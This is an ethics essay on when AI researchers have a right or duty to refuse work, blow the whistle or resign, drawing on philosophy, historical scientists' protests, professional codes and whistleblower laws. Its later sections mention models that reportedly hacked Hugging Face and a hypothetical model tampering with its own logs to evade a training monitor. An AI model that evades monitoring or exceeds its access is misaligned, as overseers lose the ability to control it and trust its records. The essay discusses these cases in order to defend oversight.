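If a researcher has a right to refuse work, other people shouldn't force her to do it or punish her for declining. If she has a duty to refuse, she would act wrongly by doing the work. She can have one without the other. For example, an engineer who mistakenly thinks a harmless translation model is dangerous might have a right to work on something else, but he does nothing wrong if he stays on the project.

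Refusal is also different from whistleblowing and sabotage. A person who refuses withholds only her own work. A whistleblower tells someone who might stop a danger about it, so she needs good evidence and has to avoid revealing details that would help someone misuse the model. A saboteur secretly damages the project. Sabotage is the hardest of the three to justify because it deceives everyone involved, and in AI it could easily backfire. If a researcher secretly corrupts the training data, her colleagues may get a model that behaves in ways they can't explain, because their training records are false.

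### Open and private refusal

The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee thinks people who object on grounds of conscience should do so openly. She writes mainly about breaking the law, but her argument also applies to refusing an assignment. Many liberal philosophers have thought that a private objector, such as a doctor who declines to perform abortions, is more conscientious than a protester who wants to change the law. Brownlee thinks the reverse, because someone who hides her objection gives us a reason to doubt that she means it. Delmas (2015), in *False Convictions and True Conscience*, sets out Brownlee's four conditions for a conscientious conviction:

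- **Consistency:** she avoids the conduct herself as far as she can.
- **Universality:** she judges it wrong when other people do it.
- **Non-evasion:** she is willing to bear the risks of acting on her conviction.
- **Dialogue:** she is willing to explain her reasons to others.

A researcher who thinks a training run is wrong but tells her manager she is too busy for it fails the last two conditions. Delmas objects that the conditions are too narrow, because they exclude many beliefs we would ordinarily call convictions. That seems right, since a researcher who hides her reasons to protect her visa may be perfectly sincere. But if nobody knows she is refusing, her refusal can't influence anyone, just as Rotblat's didn't.

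Brownlee also thinks a conviction must be more than sincere to count as conscientious. In Richard Marshall's interview with her, *conscience and conviction*, she describes parents who try to cure their daughter's diabetes by prayer alone, though they would have taken her to a doctor for a broken leg. Their belief is too incoherent to qualify. A researcher who says the risk of extinction forbids her to train models, but would gladly train them for a company that paid more, is incoherent in a similar way. Brownlee also separates conviction, which can be mistaken, from conscience, which is real moral understanding. On her view, both can ground rights, but only conscience is a reliable guide to what we should do.

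Conscience can require more than a job description does. Brownlee discusses two British community support officers who found a child drowning in a pond and radioed for a trained crew, as their rules required. The child died before help came. She thinks they should have considered their responsibility to protect people, not just the rulebook. She adds that when some people neglect their responsibilities, other people's responsibilities change. If a company's board never reads the safety reports, a researcher who has filed one may not have done enough.

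Brownlee also thinks a decent society shouldn't create jobs that carry unduly heavy moral burdens. Her example is the role some American states gave doctors at executions, which could include helping to kill a prisoner who woke up. A company that expects its engineers to decide every few weeks whether to risk everyone's lives seems to have created such jobs, and it shouldn't rely on the engineers' courage as its main safeguard.

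### How much can morality ask?

A duty to refuse depends partly on what refusing would cost. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that each of us may give our own interests extra weight, up to some limit. If that weight is M, a researcher may keep her job as long as:

M × her own loss > expected harm to others

If losing the job would be a tenth as bad for her as dying, and M is 100, she may keep it only if her work causes fewer than 10 expected deaths. On the earlier illustrative figures, a researcher with a 1 in 100,000 share of a 0.01 percent risk adds 8.3 expected deaths, so she may stay. If the risk were 1 percent, the same share would add 830 expected deaths, and she would have to leave.

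Shelly Kagan objected that this permission goes too far because it treats harming people like failing to help them. Most of us think a person may keep $10,000 that could have saved a stranger's life, but nobody thinks she may kill a stranger to gain $10,000. So M should be much lower when the researcher's own work creates the danger. If M is 5, she has to leave once her work causes more than half an expected death. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that what she would lose by leaving can excuse her for staying only if she contributes very little to the danger.

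The kind of loss a researcher faces matters as well. Unvested shares, which an employee receives only if she stays long enough, are the weakest excuse, because losing them usually leaves her no poorer than she was. Having a family to support is a better excuse, especially if a sick child depends on the company's health insurance. Depending on a visa can be a better one still. Someone on an H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. These pressures may justify spending two months looking for other work before she resigns, but not two more years of training dangerous models.

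Refusing is also harder when a few employers dominate a field. Dissent's *Arms and the Man*, an essay on scientists and weapons work, observes that nobody had to bribe the scientists, because their laboratories had come to depend on defense money. A machine-learning researcher has more alternatives than they did, unless she wants to study the largest models, nearly all of which belong to a few companies.

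### Wiener and the eighteen physicists

Norbert Wiener refused to help design missiles, though he knew that his refusal would hardly hinder anyone. During the Second World War he had developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener (1947), in *A Scientist Rebels*, replied that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He thought guided missiles could be used only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He would not supply the paper, and did not expect to publish any future work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

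Wiener conceded that he was protesting only "pro forma", because the missile designer could get the paper from the government. But he was glad the paper was hard to find, because the request gave him an occasion to raise the issue, and he sent his letter to other scientists so they could make their own decisions. In *Pure Science*, James Fenwick, a writer for an American Trotskyist newspaper, called the refusal honorable but of limited use (Fenwick, 1947). It was certainly a limited way to stop missiles, but it was more useful as a letter to the next scientist who received such a request. Wiener's promise about future work also went further than the refusal, since nobody could get unpublished ideas from a government archive.

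Ten years later, 18 West German nuclear scientists refused together when their government was considering atomic weapons for its new army. Several of them first tried to talk the defense minister, Franz Josef Strauss, out of it in private. They went public after the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, called tactical nuclear weapons "especially harmless weapons", according to the University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”*. In their declaration of April 12, 1957, they explained that each such weapon could do about as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb, and argued that a small country like West Germany would be safest if it gave up nuclear weapons voluntarily.

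The *Göttingen Declaration* (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957, in translation) stated that "none of the undersigned would be ready in any way to take part" in making, testing or using atomic weapons. But the signatories offered to keep working on peaceful atomic energy. They included Max Born, who had also refused to work on the wartime bomb, and Werner Heisenberg, who had worked on Germany's uranium project.

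This promise was easy to make in one respect, because West Germany had already agreed in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest of the physicists*, finds that moral responsibility was only one of the signatories' motives and that most of the consequences for them were good, including fame. But mixed motives don't make the warning less accurate. The declaration drew a worldwide response and helped to start a protest movement the following year. The army still acquired missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, but the United States kept control of the warheads.

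### What professional codes can enforce

Engineers' professional codes already contain a duty to refuse. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, members must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public." If someone overrules an engineer's judgment and this endangers life, she must notify her employer and any other appropriate authority. If her employer insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards, she must withdraw from the project.

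The Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society for computing, adopted its current code in 2018. The code requires members to report signs of risks that might cause harm. It states that they may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing, but that careless reports can also do harm.

UNESCO went further in its 2017 *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers*. Under it, where a project undermines human welfare, dignity or human rights, researchers have the right to withdraw "if their conscience so dictates", and both a right and a responsibility to report their concerns. This text fits a worried AI researcher better than the other texts do, because it mentions conscience and doesn't require her to show that anyone has broken a rule.

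A researcher's duty to refuse is hard to enforce. A UNESCO recommendation doesn't bind governments, let alone companies, and the United States is due to leave the organization at the end of December 2026. The Association for Computing Machinery can expel a member, but people can train models without belonging to it. American state boards can revoke an engineer's license under rules like those in the engineering code. That is a serious penalty for someone who designs bridges, but software engineers rarely have a license. The national licensing exam for them began in 2013 and ended in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

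Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, says that if experts disagreed about a bridge's safety as they do about AI's, the authorities would close the bridge immediately. Engineers can also refuse to sign the plans for a bridge, and nobody may build it without a licensed engineer's signature, but AI developers can start a training run without one.

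### Why refuse together?

An employer can often replace one researcher who refuses, but not if most of her possible replacements refuse too. A group is also more likely to outnumber any surplus staff, as with the 401 out of 1,000 researchers who could together stop a model that none of them could stop alone.

People's willingness to refuse depends on what others do. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much this can matter. In a group of 100 researchers, one might refuse whatever happens, another once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first refusal would lead to the second, then the third, until all 100 had refused. But if the researcher who needed one example needed two instead, one person would refuse and nobody would follow. An outsider would conclude that only one researcher cared, even though the group was almost exactly as willing to refuse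 as before.

It therefore helps if people know what their colleagues would do. Employees of Google and OpenAI made this argument in an open letter about military AI. They accused the American government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and wrote that this works only "if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Researchers could go further and promise to stop a certain kind of work if, say, 40 percent of the people doing it at every leading lab promised the same, so that nobody would have to go first.

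American labor law also gives some protection to workers who act together. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled for seven machinists whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop. But the law mainly protects action over employees' own pay and conditions, and it excludes supervisors. Researchers who stopped work because a model endangered the public would have a much weaker claim, unless they could show that the dispute was also about their own working conditions.

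### The biologists who stopped

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. The molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses right-handed sugars; a mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect one. Viruses and other organisms that keep natural bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The scientists feared that it could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

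Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, a co-author, had been working toward a mirror cell but changed course after studying the risks. She and her colleagues recommended that research aimed at making mirror bacteria not be permitted, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed the bacteria would be safe. They published a technical report of about 300 pages so other biologists could check their reasoning. They wanted research on mirror molecules to continue because it could lead to useful drugs.

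The biologists had several advantages over AI researchers. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. Few laboratories had the skills, no company was earning billions from the work, and those who gave it up could continue closely related research. The case still shows that scientists can turn against their own goal before anyone has been hurt. It also suggests that they should do so early, since refusing is harder once thousands of careers depend on the project.

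### The July 2026 letter

AI company staff published "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The signatories asked Washington to back international work on tools and rules that would let the world control the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although news reports described the letter as a call for a slowdown. According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, their reasons were that AI research might soon become automated, that progress could then outrun human control, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone.

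There were 1,134 signatures on the first day and Willison later counted 1,324. The earlier total included these shares of each company's staff, which Mowshowitz quotes from a tally based on LinkedIn's employee numbers:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 out of about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 out of about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 out of about 10,200 |

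The staff figures presumably include many people who don't train models, and senior researchers signed in unusually large numbers, so the percentages understate the group's influence. But the signatories didn't promise to stop doing anything. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the companies' leaders, "They could just stop," as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026).

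His complaint is fairer to Dario Amodei, who signed the letter and runs a company, than to an engineer who has no say over its plans. The engineer could still have said what work she would refuse, as the German physicists did. Most signatories also risked little. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

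John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, said the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate (ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026)). That may be its main achievement, because after July a researcher who feared she was the only worried person at her company could see that she wasn't.

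The government did much less than the signatories wanted. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*) reports that Trump saw AI as a contest with China and that Congress was divided and inactive.

At the end of the month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House to adopt stronger internal controls and independent audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says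 AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Audits could help, but they are not the international tools for pacing AI that the letter requested. It is hard to attribute the audits to the letter, because the Hugging Face break-in and the executives' own warnings also added pressure for such measures.

### Laws that protect disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes safety researchers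 but may not include researchers who train models.

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. Since August 2, 2026, it has expressly applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, usually if the authorities have failed to act within three months or the public is in imminent danger. The report must still concern a breach of the law, so an employee who reports a frightening but lawful project may have no protection.

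Senators and representatives from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025, but it has not passed. It would protect employees who warn of substantial and specific dangers to the public, even if no law has been broken. Employees who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

Contracts can also keep people from speaking. In 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped these terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares. The Hill reported that soon afterward 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, asked the companies to stop banning criticism about risks. American companies can't lawfully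 use such agreements to stop people from reporting crimes to the government, and SB 53 forbids terms that would prevent the reports it protects. But a company can still offer to pay a departing researcher not to discuss work that is dangerous but legal.

### Few laws protect refusal

Nearly all these rules protect someone who reports a danger to the right person, but not someone who only refuses to do the work. In the 1970s, Grace Pierce, a doctor at the drug company Ortho, refused to work toward human trials of a medicine for infants and others because it contained a lot of saccharin, which scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project and she resigned. In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled against her. It accepted that an employer may not fire someone for refusing to violate a clear public policy, but thought research would become chaotic if one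 doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued.

The court's worry is reasonable, but it applies to a right to stop a project, not a right to stay out of one. Since 1990, Britain's fertility and embryology law has let anyone with a conscientious objection decline to take part in the work it regulates, including embryo research, which goes on without them. Brownlee, in *Response to Moral Wounds*, holds that successful conscientious objection should carry no penalty.

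| Law | Protects disclosure? | Protects refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, for certain safety staff | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, for breaches of EU law | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes, including for dangers that break no law | No |
| California's general labor code | Yes, for suspected lawbreaking | Only if the work would break the law |
| New York's general labor law | Yes | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes the work is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to the public |
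| British embryo research law | Not its subject | Yes |

New York's law comes closest to what an AI researcher needs, but most frontier labs are based in California. A court might also decide that a 10 percent chance of extinction at some unknown date is not a specific danger. Lawmakers could provide much of the missing protection by letting researchers decline work on frontier models without losing their jobs, if they explain why and accept a reasonable transfer. Small companies with no other work for them would need an exception. Protecting somebody hired only to train models is harder, because they could object to the whole job. The right might therefore have to include a few months' pay instead of a permanent job.

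### One researcher's decision

Hema trains models at a large lab in California. She has two children, an H-1B visa and shares that vest next year. A monitoring system keeps pausing her training run because the model seems to be tampering with its own logs. Her manager asks her to turn the monitor off so the team can meet its deadline.

A researcher asked to turn off a safeguard that pauses a run does better to object openly than to say she has turned it off and secretly leave it running. The deception would be milder than most sabotage and might prevent a disaster. But her colleagues would misunderstand why the run kept pausing, and if they caught her, they might not believe her next warning.

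Hema objects by writing to her manager, describing what the monitor found, and saying what evidence would persuade her that it was a false alarm. The burden on her is so small that she clearly has a duty to do this. Writing it down also gives her a record if the company ignores her. According to a *New York Times* report that Duball describes, OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the surviving emails showed it.

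She should also read her company's published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If the company promised in its framework to use monitoring during training, turning the monitor off may break state law, and California's labor code would then protect her for refusing. Without that promise, she may have no legal protection, even though the danger is the same.

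If her manager insists, she should refuse the task and ask for other work. By doing it, she would directly remove a safeguard from a model that may already be evading control, and a deadline can't justify that. A transfer lets her keep her visa and income, but it doesn't end her responsibility, because a colleague may turn off the monitor the next morning. She still knows about the tampering, so she should tell the safety team and use the company's anonymous reporting channel. If nobody acts, she can go to the attorney general, after asking a lawyer whether SB 53 covers someone in her position.

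If the company won't transfer Hema, or moves her to work that is just as dangerous, she should resign. Her shares are no reason to stay. Jacob Coxon could leave the whole industry at 27, but Hema may need another job in it within 60 days, so she has good reason to look for a new visa sponsor first, as long as she doesn't turn off the monitor while she looks. When she leaves, she shouldn't take confidential files or accept extra money for a promise of silence.

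**Public warning.** Most people who resign don't have a duty to warn the public. Hema might, because she knows of a particular danger that outsiders can't discover. If the company and the authorities have had a fair chance to act and have done nothing, she should tell the public that the lab removed the monitor and why that matters. She can leave out how the model tampered with its logs. Going public is the riskiest step legally, since SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to newspapers, and a parent who stopped at the attorney general would deserve very little blame.

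The order depends on how much time there is. If the run will finish in three months, Hema can take each step and wait for an answer. If it will finish on Friday, she should object, refuse and call the attorney general's office on the same day.
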